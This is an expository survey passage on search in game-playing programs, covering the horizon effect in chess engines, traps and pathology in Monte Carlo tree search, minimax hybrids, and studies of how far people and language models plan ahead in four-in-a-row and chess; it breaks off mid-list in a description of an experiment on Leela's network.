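In what Berliner called the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain that it could have had later in a better form, or arranges its moves so that an unattainable gain seems attainable. He thought other researchers had largely overlooked this effect.

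In one position, White would like a knight on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away as soon as it arrives. A five-ply search finds a line in which White exchanges pawns, then rooks, and plays the knight to e5 on the fifth ply. The search ends there, so it misses Black's reply. The program therefore makes the pawn exchange, which it can't take back, for an advantage it won't get.

In another of his positions, the gain is real but the program takes it too soon. White can exchange pawns to open a file, one of the board's columns, and then move a rook onto it. A three-ply search ends there and credits White with control of the file. On the next ply, Black contests it with a rook. White should have moved the rook first, because Black could not stop White from opening the file later. By exchanging early, the program loses the value of keeping that choice open, as did the planner who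 built on the wild land too soon.

The same haste can spoil an easy win. Berliner's example is an endgame in which White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from becoming a queen. A program searching three plies ahead advances the pawn at once, because Black must give up a knight to stop it. White then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Moving the bishop twice first would have let the pawn through safely. Even a five-ply search wouldn't reveal this better plan, so Berliner didn't blame the search. He thought the program needed the knowledge that a gain already in view might be available in a better form.

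The positive horizon effect is harder to repair than the negative one. A program can test whether it has really avoided a loss by searching a little further. To find out whether a gain will improve, it must consider waiting, and the benefit of waiting may lie well beyond the horizon.

### Extending the search where it matters

Some programs of Berliner's time tested a newly preferred line by searching it two plies further. In the bishop position this works, because the extra plies include Black's pawn move to c4 and the quiescence search then finds the capture. Berliner pointed out that this method misses any threat that needs more than one quiet move.

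Other extensions depend on the type of move. The program searches a line one ply deeper after a check or a recapture. A check and its answer then use up one ply of the search instead of two, so a player needs about twice as many checks to hide the same loss. A program that adds a full ply for every check may never finish. The method in UC Irvine's notes avoids this by counting depth in twenty-fourths of a ply and always adding back less than one ply, so every move uses up some depth.

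A recapture extension would help with the rook sacrifice in the bishop position, where the black knight takes back on the same square. It would not help with the earlier pawn sacrifice, because White's pawn advance captured nothing, so Black's reply was not a recapture. Marsland describes a position with the same problem, in which Black is about to lose a queen to a bishop. Black puts four pawns in the bishop's path, one at a time, and the bishop takes each one. After these eight plies, a search with a simple quiescence routine may still count the queen as saved.

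Extending every capture would cover these cases, but the search can become too large when a position offers many captures. Plaat describes partial-depth extensions as the response to this problem. Plaat also writes that search extensions reportedly reduce search pathology, in which deeper search makes the errors worse.

Singular extensions identify forced moves without using a list of move types. At a given position, the program:

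1. searches the available moves to a reduced depth;
2. checks whether one move scores better than all the others by more than a set margin;
3. searches that move more deeply if it does.

Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) developed the method for ChipTest, which had just won the North American computer championship. They reported evidence that the extensions mattered more than ChipTest's speed, which many people had credited. The method needs no knowledge of chess and can recognise a forced reply to a quiet threat as easily as a forced reply to a check. It does nothing when two replies are about equally good, even if the player has to choose one of them. It also wouldn't teach a program to wait before opening a file.

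### Passing as a test for threats

A null move is a pass, which the rules of chess forbid but a program can still try in its search. Programs mostly use it to save time. If a player could pass and still have a score too good for the opponent to allow, the program stops searching that position, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. UC Irvine's version searches two plies less deeply after a pass than after a real move.

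The same calculation can reveal a threat. If a player's score drops sharply when that player passes, the opponent must be threatening something, and the program should search further before using the evaluation.

The null move repairs a weakness in standing pat. Suppose the program searches the bishop position one ply further, to where Black's pawn has reached c4 and it is White's turn. The bishop is attacked and trapped but still on the board, so White can stand pat and the quiescence search counts the bishop as safe. After a null move, Black takes the bishop and White's score falls by 3, which shows that White can't rely on standing pat.

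At the original three-ply horizon it is Black's turn, and the threat still needs the quiet move to c4, so a pass by Black would reveal nothing about it. The null-move test also fails when a player would prefer to pass, as Black would have in the Fischer–Taimanov endgame. UC Irvine's notes therefore recommend null moves only when many pieces remain, and never twice in a row. Even then, skipping a position because of a shallow search can make the program miss an important line.

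Berliner wanted a more thorough solution, in which the same rules govern the search before and after the horizon. His program, CAPS-II, searched only tactical lines and had no fixed depth limit in principle. When a line lost material, the program identified the cause and concentrated on moves that could remedy it. It regularly reached ten plies, twice the depth of the best programs, and solved some problems that they couldn't. But it didn't play complete games well, and he acknowledged that it failed some problems that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved.

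### What greater depth changed

In 1973 Berliner claimed that the kind of chess program then in use could not be extended to master level. Marsland records that Belle, which used special hardware to search deeper, earned a US master rating in 1983, and that Deep Thought reached a rating of 2500 in 1989. Such programs therefore became stronger than Berliner had thought possible, but they kept the horizon effect, as he had predicted. In 1991 Marsland still wrote that "all programs exhibit this phenomenon". *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program that learned its evaluation function, explains that no depth limit can remove the effect, because there is always a horizon.

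Searching deeper makes it much less worthwhile to push a loss past the horizon. Suppose a loss of 3 points will occur on the fifth ply, and each delaying sacrifice gives up 1 point and pushes the loss back two plies. A six-ply search can hide the loss with one sacrifice, which seems to save 2 points. A nine-ply search would need three sacrifices in the same line, giving up as much as the loss itself. A thirty-ply search would need thirteen. Hiding a nearby loss from a deep search is worthwhile only if the delaying moves give up almost nothing, although the search may still misjudge a loss that begins near its horizon.

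Friedel's article, first published in German in 1983, includes an endgame that Black wins by letting a rook be captured. Many programs of the time put four pawns in the attacking bishop's path to save the rook, and only drew. When Friedel republished the article in 2020, he wanted readers to see this mistake for themselves, but the website's engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

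Friedel also found a way to exploit the effect. In another endgame, White can take a black knight at once, but Black then wins with the remaining pawns. Friedel instead moved the white king away from the knight. The CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, calculated that Black's winning king move would let White come back and take the knight. On its third level of difficulty, it gave up one pawn and later another to delay losing the knight, and the game ended in a draw. Leaving the knight saved White from a loss, but it would make no sense against a player who looked far enough ahead.

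Hyatt recalls that the effect was very common in the 1970s, when programs searched four or five plies. By 2006 he considered it still present but much less obvious, because programs searched deeper and used better extensions. His judgement carries weight because he had been writing chess programs for decades, but it isn't a measurement of how often the effect occurred.

Case reports like these can show that the fault exists and how it works. The best evidence comes from watching one program change its choice as it searches deeper. In *Horizon effect*, a forum thread for chess programmers, Bicknell, Nordlandia and Muller discuss such a case, and Muller posted the engine's log from a chess variant played on a much larger board. At five plies the engine scored its favourite move at −8.97, but at six plies the score fell to −18.37. The engine then switched to sacrificing a piece first, which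 used up two plies and raised the score to −12.40. It kept this choice from about a minute and a half into the search until almost 70 minutes, when a nine-ply search found that the same reply still refuted the plan. Only the depth had changed, so the log is convincing evidence of the mechanism.

These reports can't show how often the effect occurs, since people collected the positions because a program misjudged them. To find out, a researcher would need to take random positions from ordinary games and count how often a deeper search rejects a sacrifice that a shallower one chose. Counting only bad moves would miss some cases, because a program can choose the right move for the wrong reason. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* describes an early program that found the correct first move of a composed problem, apparently by foreseeing checkmate eleven plies later. A reader rearranged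 the pieces and showed that the program was only delaying an enemy pawn's promotion until it fell beyond the search horizon. When the program searched all night, it switched to a losing move.

ChessBase reports that today's programs solve that problem in a second or two and search 30 to 40 plies. However, *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish 14, a leading engine, searches promising lines more deeply than its stated depth and others less deeply or not at all. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, moves that programs once searched to extra depth are now often just exempt from these reductions. If the reply that refutes a sacrifice looks unpromising, the engine may therefore take longer to find it than its stated depth suggests.

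Chess engines can still misjudge unusual positions. University at Buffalo's *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* analyses an endgame from the 2006 world championship match in which long forcing lines, a horizon effect and a quiescence search that stops too early all distort the scores. But not every misjudgement by a modern engine is a horizon effect. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which the engine Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position that the opponent can't break into. Stockfish failed to recognise the fortress, overvalued extra material that it couldn't use, and kept manoeuvring until the game was drawn after 132 moves. It wasn't delaying a loss, and searching a few plies further would have shown it the same material and the same closed position.

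## Constructed games in which search misses a short forced loss

The horizon effect hides losses that a program can delay past the depth of its search. Monte Carlo tree search can also miss a forced loss only a few plies away, even while it searches other lines twenty plies deep. Researchers have studied this weakness in real chess positions and in artificial games designed so that they know the right move in every position.

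### How UCT decides where to look

UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, starts with a tree that contains only the current position. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It moves down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each position by the formula below.
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds that position.
3. It estimates the new position's value, either with an evaluation function or with a playout, which means playing random moves to the end of the game.
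4. It adds the result to the running average of every move on the path it took.

On the agent's turns, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × √( ln n / m )

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the position, and m is the number of times the search has tried the move there. On the opponent's turns, it subtracts the bonus and chooses the lowest value. Untried moves come first. When time runs out, the agent plays the move with the best average.

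The bonus makes the search return to moves it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how often. Suppose c is 0.4 and a position has had 1,000 visits. A move with an average of 0.10 after 900 tries scores 0.135, and a move with an average of 0 after 100 tries scores 0.105, so the search picks the first move again. If the second move's average were 0.04, it would score 0.145 and get the next visit.

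Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 and proved that it finds the best move if it runs for long enough. As visits accumulate, the search chooses the best replies more often, so each move's average result approaches its minimax value. Until the averages are close to those values, the search can still choose a bad move.

### A refutation hidden in an average

In the made-up game, Grab earns 3 and one of the ten replies costs the agent 8. UCT handles this easily. After it has tried each reply once, Grab's average is 2.2. If the simulated opponent then chooses the damaging reply on the next nine visits, the average falls to −1.2, which is below the lowest average Consolidate can have.

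Now return to the version in which the punishment takes two exact replies. After the right reply to Grab, the agent has ten possible answers, and for each answer only one of the opponent's ten follow-ups costs the agent 8. Every other line leaves the agent 3 points ahead. If UCT has visited Grab 1,000 times and spread those visits evenly, only ten of them have hit an exact follow-up, and the average is 2.92. Suppose the search now finds the follow-up to every answer and plays it on every later visit:

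| Further visits to Grab | Average for Grab |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 |
| 500 | 0.28 |
| 981 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | −2.36 |
| 15,000 | −4.51 |

The agent would still choose Grab for almost a thousand more visits after the search had found the complete refutation. A four-ply minimax search would value Grab at −5 as soon as it finished, because the 990 harmless results don't affect the minimax value.

UCT can also take a long time to find the refutation. When it discovers the follow-up to one of the agent's ten answers, it switches to another that still looks safe, so it has to refute all ten. Until it does, most of its visits go to lines in which the opponent has missed the win, and it searches those lines ever deeper. In effect, UCT starts by treating a competent opponent as partly random and corrects this only as visits accumulate.

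### Traps in real chess positions

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) measured how often such refutations occur in chess. It calls a position a level-k search trap if a player has just moved into it and the opponent can force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the mistake is enough to detect the trap. The definition excludes wins too deep for any real opponent to find.

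They took 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which GNU Chess chose two moves in three and the rest were random. They checked each game after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies for legal moves that led into a shallow trap. At 47 plies, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and 15% of the others had at least one such move. These figures count every available blunder, including absurd ones, rather than how often players fell into a trap, but they show that a chess program has to be ready for traps throughout the game.

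In chess, one line of play can end abruptly while a similar line continues for dozens of moves, because the result depends on a single piece, the king. This can't happen in Go, where a player wins by controlling more territory over the whole board. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that this difference helps explain why UCT succeeded in Go and struggled in chess.

They then gave UCT about as many positions to examine as minimax needed to find each trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for one chess position at each level. The correct value of each trap move is −1.

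| Level of the trap | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT rated the trap move below its top-rated move in all four cases, so it would have avoided the losses. But at levels 5 and 7 the two ratings differed by 0.01 or less, which is far too little to reliably distinguish a good move from a forced loss.

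Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT had missed the trap because it visited it too rarely. They started the search inside the trap and allowed it ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3, UCT's estimate quickly fell to −1. At level 5 it stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 UCT found the win in some runs and missed it in others. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of its effort went to positions deeper than the five plies that mattered. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% went deeper than seven plies, and some lines reached twenty. These results are detailed but come from very few positions, so they explain the failure better than they measure how often it happens.

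### Traps that cost material

Most bad chess moves lose a piece or a good position before they lose the game. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, therefore define a soft trap, in which the opponent can force their evaluation score up by at least a set amount within k moves. Of the 50 grandmaster games they examined, 52% contained at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

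In one position, Black is in check and a two-ply search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps a black rook. Black can delay the loss by giving check with a bishop, but must give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. The correct move is a quiet pawn advance that stops White's pawn.

The same study tested whether UCT was weak in chess because it lacked a good evaluation function. When random playouts were the only source of scores, UCT scored 74% against a two-ply minimax search and 96% against a six-ply one, in 100-game matches where both methods examined similar numbers of positions. Averaging probably helped UCT because it smooths out lucky playouts, while minimax tends to select them. When both methods used GNU Chess's evaluation function, UCT with 50,000 visits was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. The evaluation function made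 UCT much stronger than its playout version, but it still fell far behind minimax, which is good evidence that its search method was at fault.

Ramanujan and colleagues also built artificial trees twenty plies deep, in which one first move wins by force and the other is a trap that looks better on average. They counted the visits UCT needed before its value for the starting position came close to a win. When the agent's winning moves were near the top of the tree and the opponent's refutation was far down, UCT needed about 560 visits if its early samples favoured the right move and 3,800 if they favoured the trap. As in the Grab example, the average is useful only after other results outweigh the good results from the bad move.

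They found that the time grows exponentially with the depth of the decisive moves. In a game with two moves at every position, a player with a forced win d plies deep has to find the win in 2^(d/2) lines, because the opponent can choose either move at each turn. A planner without an opponent needs to find only one good line.

### The worst case for UCT

Even without an opponent, UCT can need an enormous number of visits to find the best reward. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a single-player tree with D choices in a row, each between stopping and continuing. Continuing every time earns 1. Stopping at the first choice earns (D − 1)/D, stopping at the second earns (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. With D = 20, stopping immediately earns 0.95, and stopping at any later choice earns less. UCT therefore keeps returning to the options that stop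 early.

They concluded that the time before UCT first reaches the reward of 1 grows like a tower of exponentials, each one the exponent of the next. For a variant with a larger exploration bonus, they derived a double-exponential lower bound. Their published minimum of 10^156,837 visits at D = 20 is wrong because it adds the proof's exponents of D as 1 + 2 + 3 + … instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With the correct sum, the bound at D = 20 is below one visit.

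The conclusion also holds for deeper trees, because the number of visits needed at least doubles with each level above the reward and roughly squares with each level once it passes D⁴. But the construction has only one good ending among a huge number of bad ones. That can't happen to a player with a forced win in a two-player game, because the player must have an answer to every reply, so there are many winning endings.

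### When more search makes the choice worse

In lookahead pathology, which Plaat calls search pathology, an agent that searches more chooses worse moves. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) trace the idea to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl in the early 1980s on minimax in artificial games. In these games, now known as P-games, the researcher labels each final position a win or a loss at random, independently of its neighbours.

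A rough calculation shows why searching deeper can hurt there. Suppose each player always has two moves, and the evaluation function mislabels 5% of positions at every depth. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A one-ply search mislabels the lost position if it gets either of those wrong, which happens 9.75% of the time. A won position usually has only one winning move, so misjudging that move is often enough to make the search miss the win. If about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, the proportion that stays constant from level to level, the error rate rises to about 7% after two plies and 10% after four. After ten plies, the search mislabels more than a fifth of positions.

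This calculation assumes that neighbouring positions are unrelated. In real games, a player who is a rook ahead usually stays ahead after most moves, so one mistaken score among many is less likely to change the result. Nau in 1983, and Scheucher and Kaindl in 1998, tested this explanation with trees in which a final position's value is the sum of values collected along the path to it. Positions that share most of a path then have similar values, and the pathology disappeared. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology is strongest when players have many moves, neighbouring positions differ sharply in value, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. They didn't find it to be widespread in real games, although it could occur in some chess endings and other subgames, and in variants of the board game Kalah.

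### Artificial games that mislead UCT

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT could suffer from the same problem. They built games from the top down, labelling every position as a win for one side or the other:

- If the player to move is losing, every move loses.
- If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win. Each other move throws it away with a fixed probability, the critical rate.

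At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake. At 1, a winning player has exactly one correct move at every turn. Both players have the same rate, so the game favours neither.

In their main experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan used games 50 plies deep and varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the constant c and the evaluation function. To make the scores realistic, they drew them from the range that the chess engine Stockfish gives to winning and losing positions when it doesn't search. They generated 500 games for each setting and compared how often UCT chose correctly after 10 visits and after as many as 100,000.

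| Critical rate | Effect of more search on UCT |
|---|---|
| 1 | Worse choices at every setting tested |
| 0.9 | Worse choices mainly with many moves per position and a large c |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

The result at a critical rate of 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep. Minimax also got worse with depth, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed little or no pathology in the older P-games, but those games had to be small because the computer had to store the whole tree.

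Averaging explains much of this. At a critical rate of 1 with two moves per position, the correct move always leads to a win for the agent and the wrong move always leads to a loss. One ply further down, 100% of the positions after the correct move are wins, compared with 50% after the wrong move. A ply after that, the shares are 50% and 25%. The gap halves with every ply and is under two percentage points six plies down. With ten moves per position, it shrinks tenfold each time. A search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results therefore gathers more and more positions that give almost no evidence about which move is right.

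Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can defeat UCT even with a perfect evaluation function. Their theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1 and requires the exploration constant c to be at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a search of N positions. For N = 100, that is about 330, compared with the 0.4 that worked best in the chess experiments, so the theorem applies only to a search that explores almost without regard to results. In practice, pathology appeared at much lower values of c. Coquelin and Munos had recommended more exploration to fix UCT's slow progress, but in these games it made the problem worse.

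To see whether real chess resembles such games, Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate in samples of about 20,000 positions. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9. That share is probably too high, because the estimates considered only which side the engine favoured. A move that turned a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counted as turning a win into a loss, even if both positions were drawn.

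The artificial games also keep the critical rate constant, whereas in real chess almost any move will do in some positions and only one will in others. The games also treat evaluation errors as independent from one position to the next, but a chess engine that misjudges a fortress will misjudge it again a move later. Some of the pathology may come from assuming independence, but not all of it, since the pathology also appeared with perfect scores when c was large.

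The experiments show that more search can make UCT worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether this happens in any game people play, and they recommend plotting an agent's performance against its search effort before relying on more computing time. The evidence on shallow traps applies much better to such games because it comes from chess.

### Adding minimax to Monte Carlo search

An obvious fix is to run short minimax searches inside the larger search. Baier and Winands tried this in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids* to choose moves during playouts, to check a position in the tree after a set number of visits, and to look for a proof when the search has just found a forced loss nearby. None of the versions used an evaluation function, so the short searches could detect only wins and losses.

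Their opponent was a Monte Carlo program that already recorded proven wins and losses, which made it better than plain UCT at avoiding traps. Each program had one second per move. After choosing the best settings in trial matches, Baier and Winands tested most of them again in 5,000 new games, so luck in the trials doesn't inflate the results below. The games are listed by how many shallow traps they have, starting with the most. Catch the Lion is a small relative of Japanese chess, and in Breakthrough players race a piece to the far side of the board.

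| Game | Minimax in playouts | Minimax in the tree | Minimax after a forced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion | 94.8% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Breakthrough | Below 50% | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Connect-4 | 72.1% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 43.7% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

For the two methods that don't change the playouts, the gains follow the number of traps exactly. This matches what the trap explanation predicts, though four games are too few to establish a general rule. Othello has few traps because a game usually ends only when the board is full.

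The poor result for playouts in Breakthrough comes mostly from the time the extra searches take. When both programs had the same number of playouts instead of the same time, the version with two-ply searches won 83.2% of games. In Connect-4, one-ply searches made the program worse even with equal numbers of playouts, winning only 36.3%. Baier and Winands suspect that such playouts can make a winning position look lost, because the agent has no immediate win to find and moves at random, while the opponent exploits every mistake. A two-ply search lets the agent foresee the opponent's reply.

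Other hybrids use each method in different parts of a game. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* describes one for Mancala that relies on UCT where few positions end the game, since UCT makes better decisions there. Baier (2012), in *Research Summary*, proposed watching for sudden changes in a move's results so that the search could revise an overoptimistic average faster. That would address the delay in the Grab example without adding minimax.

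With an evaluation function, the short searches can also help in positions where neither player is about to win. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, Baier and Winands (2018) used a minimax score as the starting average for a position in the tree. For instance, a score of 0.6 with a weight of 100 counts as 100 visits with 60 wins, and real results gradually outweigh it. This was the strongest of their hybrids in Othello, Breakthrough and Catch the Lion. In Breakthrough it also beat a well-tuned minimax program, so the combination was stronger there than either method alone.

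In *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* (2026), Monte Carlo tree search won about 99% of games against a shallow minimax search, but minimax won more often when it searched five plies or deeper. The test used only 100 games, and minimax may need to search many more plies to compete at a different game.

A better evaluation function might remove much of the problem. Baier and Winands noted that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and used Monte Carlo tree search, seemed to avoid traps surprisingly well because of its learned evaluation. They still considered Monte Carlo search more vulnerable to traps than minimax, whichever evaluation function it uses.

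## Measuring how far people and language models look ahead

Unlike a chess program, people and language models can't list the positions they examined. Researchers therefore use their moves to infer how far ahead they looked, or look inside a network for signs of positions that haven't arisen yet.

### Inferring depth from people's moves

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied people playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square.

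One method uses a program that imitates human players. The program scores positions by simple features, such as two or three pieces in a line, searches a tree of moves and replies, and passes the scores back up the tree by minimax. Researchers fit the program by adjusting its settings until it gives the highest possible probability to the moves people actually made. The trees the fitted program builds are an estimate of the trees in people's heads.

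People looked 4 to 6 plies ahead by this measure, and more expert players looked further, according to the summary in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The version with tree search predicted people's moves consistently better than a version that scored only the position after each move.

The exact number of plies estimated depends on the program's features. If experts recognise patterns that these features leave out, this knowledge could appear in the fit as extra depth.

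Beginners seem to plan differently, using quick simulations that don't look far ahead (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*). This is a reasonable choice for a newcomer because it gives fair accuracy for little effort.

Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people also tend to abandon a line once it runs into a large loss. A player with this habit could still see what is wrong with Grab, because the loss comes at the end of that line. The habit does harm when a larger gain follows an early loss, as in a chess sacrifice.

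### Search trees in the reasoning of language models

Language models that reason before answering often write out moves and replies, which appear to show their search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* uses this text to study how models play four-in-a-row. The game was chosen partly because models were probably trained on much less text about it than about chess or Go, and so are less likely to play from memory.

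The tournament had 27 entrants, with some models entered twice, at two reasoning settings. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning texts.

GPT-5 converted each text into a tree of moves. Moves the player considered making became first-level branches, the replies the player expected from the opponent went one level below, and so on. The prompt limited each tree to moves that the text named explicitly. On 140 texts that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's in maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and in its entirety in 75%. Most of the mismatches were small, and GPT-5 didn't systematically leave out the deeper moves.

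The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. A typical model therefore often wrote down its own possible moves but none of the opponent's replies.

Models that built larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The researchers take this as causal evidence that more search improves play. It shows that more reasoning helps, but the model could also have used the extra reasoning for other things, such as checking the board more carefully.

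The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate. Once the researchers accounted for that number, they found no detectable relationship between how far ahead a model looked and how often it won. However, models that considered more first moves also tended to look further ahead, and a modest effect of looking further ahead could easily go undetected in a comparison of 14 models.

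### Which part of the tree predicts the move

A model may write out a line of play without using it when it chooses a move. To check whether this happens, the researchers tested several rules for turning a written tree into a choice. All the rules use the same function h(s), which scores a position s by the lines each player has started and how close the pieces are to the centre. They differ in how they calculate V(s), the value of a position.

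- **Full tree.** At the end of a written line, V(s) = h(s). Elsewhere, V(s) is the highest value among the next positions if the model is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.
- **Myopic.** V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each first move. Everything deeper counts for nothing.
- **Discounted.** At the end of a line, V(s) = h(s). Elsewhere, V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest value among the next positions, as in the full-tree rule).

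Here γ sets the weight of deeper positions relative to the position itself. The rule becomes the full-tree rule when γ is 1 and the myopic rule when γ is 0.

Each rule turns the values into probabilities by giving each first move a weight of e to the power of its value V. Suppose that, in the made-up game, a model has written down both first moves and the damaging reply to each.

| Rule | Grab | Consolidate | Predicted chance of Grab |
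|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −5 | −1 | 2% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 91% |
| Myopic | 3 | 0 | 95% |

Under the discounted rule, Grab is worth 3 − 8γ and Consolidate is worth −γ, so Grab scores higher whenever γ is below 3/7, the same threshold as in the earlier calculations. If the model plays Grab on turns like this one, the myopic rule fits its choices far better.

The researchers fitted the rules to 13 of the 14 models, because the other had produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the reverse in people.

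The trees still carried some information. A fourth rule, which ignored the tree and scored every legal move, predicted the models' choices less accurately than the myopic rule. The difference was largest for models whose trees included only a few moves, since knowing those moves narrows down the choice.

The result for γ depends somewhat on the scoring function. With a more general set of features, the best γ was 0 for ten models, but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The researchers describe these values as small, but 0.44 would be just enough to make the agent in the made-up game consolidate. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models.

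A myopic rule can also take account of some counterplay. The rule scores the board just after the model's move, when the opponent is about to play. If the opponent has three in a line with room for a fourth, a rule that penalizes this heavily enough will avoid the loss without any search. Of the rule's fitted settings, only the weight on the opponent's threats relative to the model's own predicted how often a model won, and models that gave those threats more weight won more often. A correlation across 13 models doesn't prove that giving threats more weight caused the wins, but it is consistent with how the game works.

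The full-tree rule may also have been at a disadvantage. The 140 texts that a person transcribed contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so the rule scored most first moves before the opponent had played and the rest after the opponent had added a piece. A move can then look worse because the model examined it more closely. If models tend to choose the moves they examine most, the full-tree rule will predict their choices badly even if the deeper lines affect those choices.

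In a check with simulated choices, the method could tell the full-tree and myopic rules apart for 12 of the 13 models. But the check doesn't rule out other ways of using the tree. For example, a model might look deeper only to check that a move it has tentatively chosen has no refutation.

### Deleting the deeper lines

In a second experiment, which didn't rely on any scoring rule, the researchers deleted parts of a model's reasoning, gave the rest back to the model as its own, and asked for a move without further thought. If the model changed its move, the deleted text had affected its choice.

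They did this with three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph by the first move it belonged to and by how many plies ahead it went. Deleting only the paragraphs that stated the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the researchers deleted those paragraphs in every version.

| What happened to the text about the chosen move | Moves changed, first model | Second model | Third model |
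|---|---|---|---|
| All of it deleted | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Paragraphs about first moves alone put back | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's replies alone also put back | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Deleting everything about the most discussed rejected move changed at most 1.2% of the moves chosen. The text about the chosen move therefore affects the decision, which some critics of written reasoning have doubted. Nearly all of its effect comes from paragraphs that mention only first moves.

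This is the strongest evidence in the study that the deeper lines have little effect, but the restored paragraphs may contain more than shallow analysis. They can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong" and comparisons between first moves. If the model reached a verdict by working through the opponent's replies, the verdict would remain after the replies were removed. A sharper test would change a deep line before the model reaches its verdict, such as by inserting a reply that refutes the move, and check whether the verdict changes.

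### How far the myopic result extends

Four-in-a-row has only 36 squares, and a good scoring function can detect many of its dangers one ply before they happen, so the results may not carry over to games in which the damage takes longer to show. The results also exclude models that return only summaries of their reasoning. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the findings don't establish how newer models plan.

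The comparison with people also needs care because the human figure of 4 to 6 plies comes from fitting a program to moves, whereas the figure of 1.78 comes from counting what models wrote down. A person explaining their thinking aloud might mention fewer plies than the fitted program suggests, and a model might consider replies without writing them down. The researchers acknowledge that the two measures differ.

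They also suggest that ignoring deep lines could be sensible. A model that often gets the board wrong after three plies may do better by ignoring its predictions at that depth. Similarly, in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, planners with poor models did better with shorter horizons. Guo and colleagues found that language models do make such mistakes. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure how accurate the written positions are at each depth, and whether models with more accurate positions rely on them more.

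Other explanations are possible. A model may be unable to pass values back through a search tree spread over thousands of words, or it may have learned in training to respond to obvious threats instead. The researchers also point out that thinking takes effort, so people have a reason to stop thinking about things that won't affect their decision. A language model may have no such reason.

If a model really does ignore its own deeper lines, it has a fault that is not among the three in the earlier table. It has looked far enough to see the opponent's reply, and may even have scored it correctly, but it doesn't use the reply to choose its move. Writing out longer lines would not help such a model.

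### Later moves inside a chess network

A network can also look ahead without writing anything down. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela. Leela normally combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, but they used it alone. It processes a position once, through 15 layers of calculation, and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, it reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

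Such a network might play well only by recognising patterns. To find positions that would be hard to solve that way, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. Each puzzle has one winning line that includes the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move (the third ply).

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which allowed a precise experiment:

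1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network.
2. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
3. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct first move.

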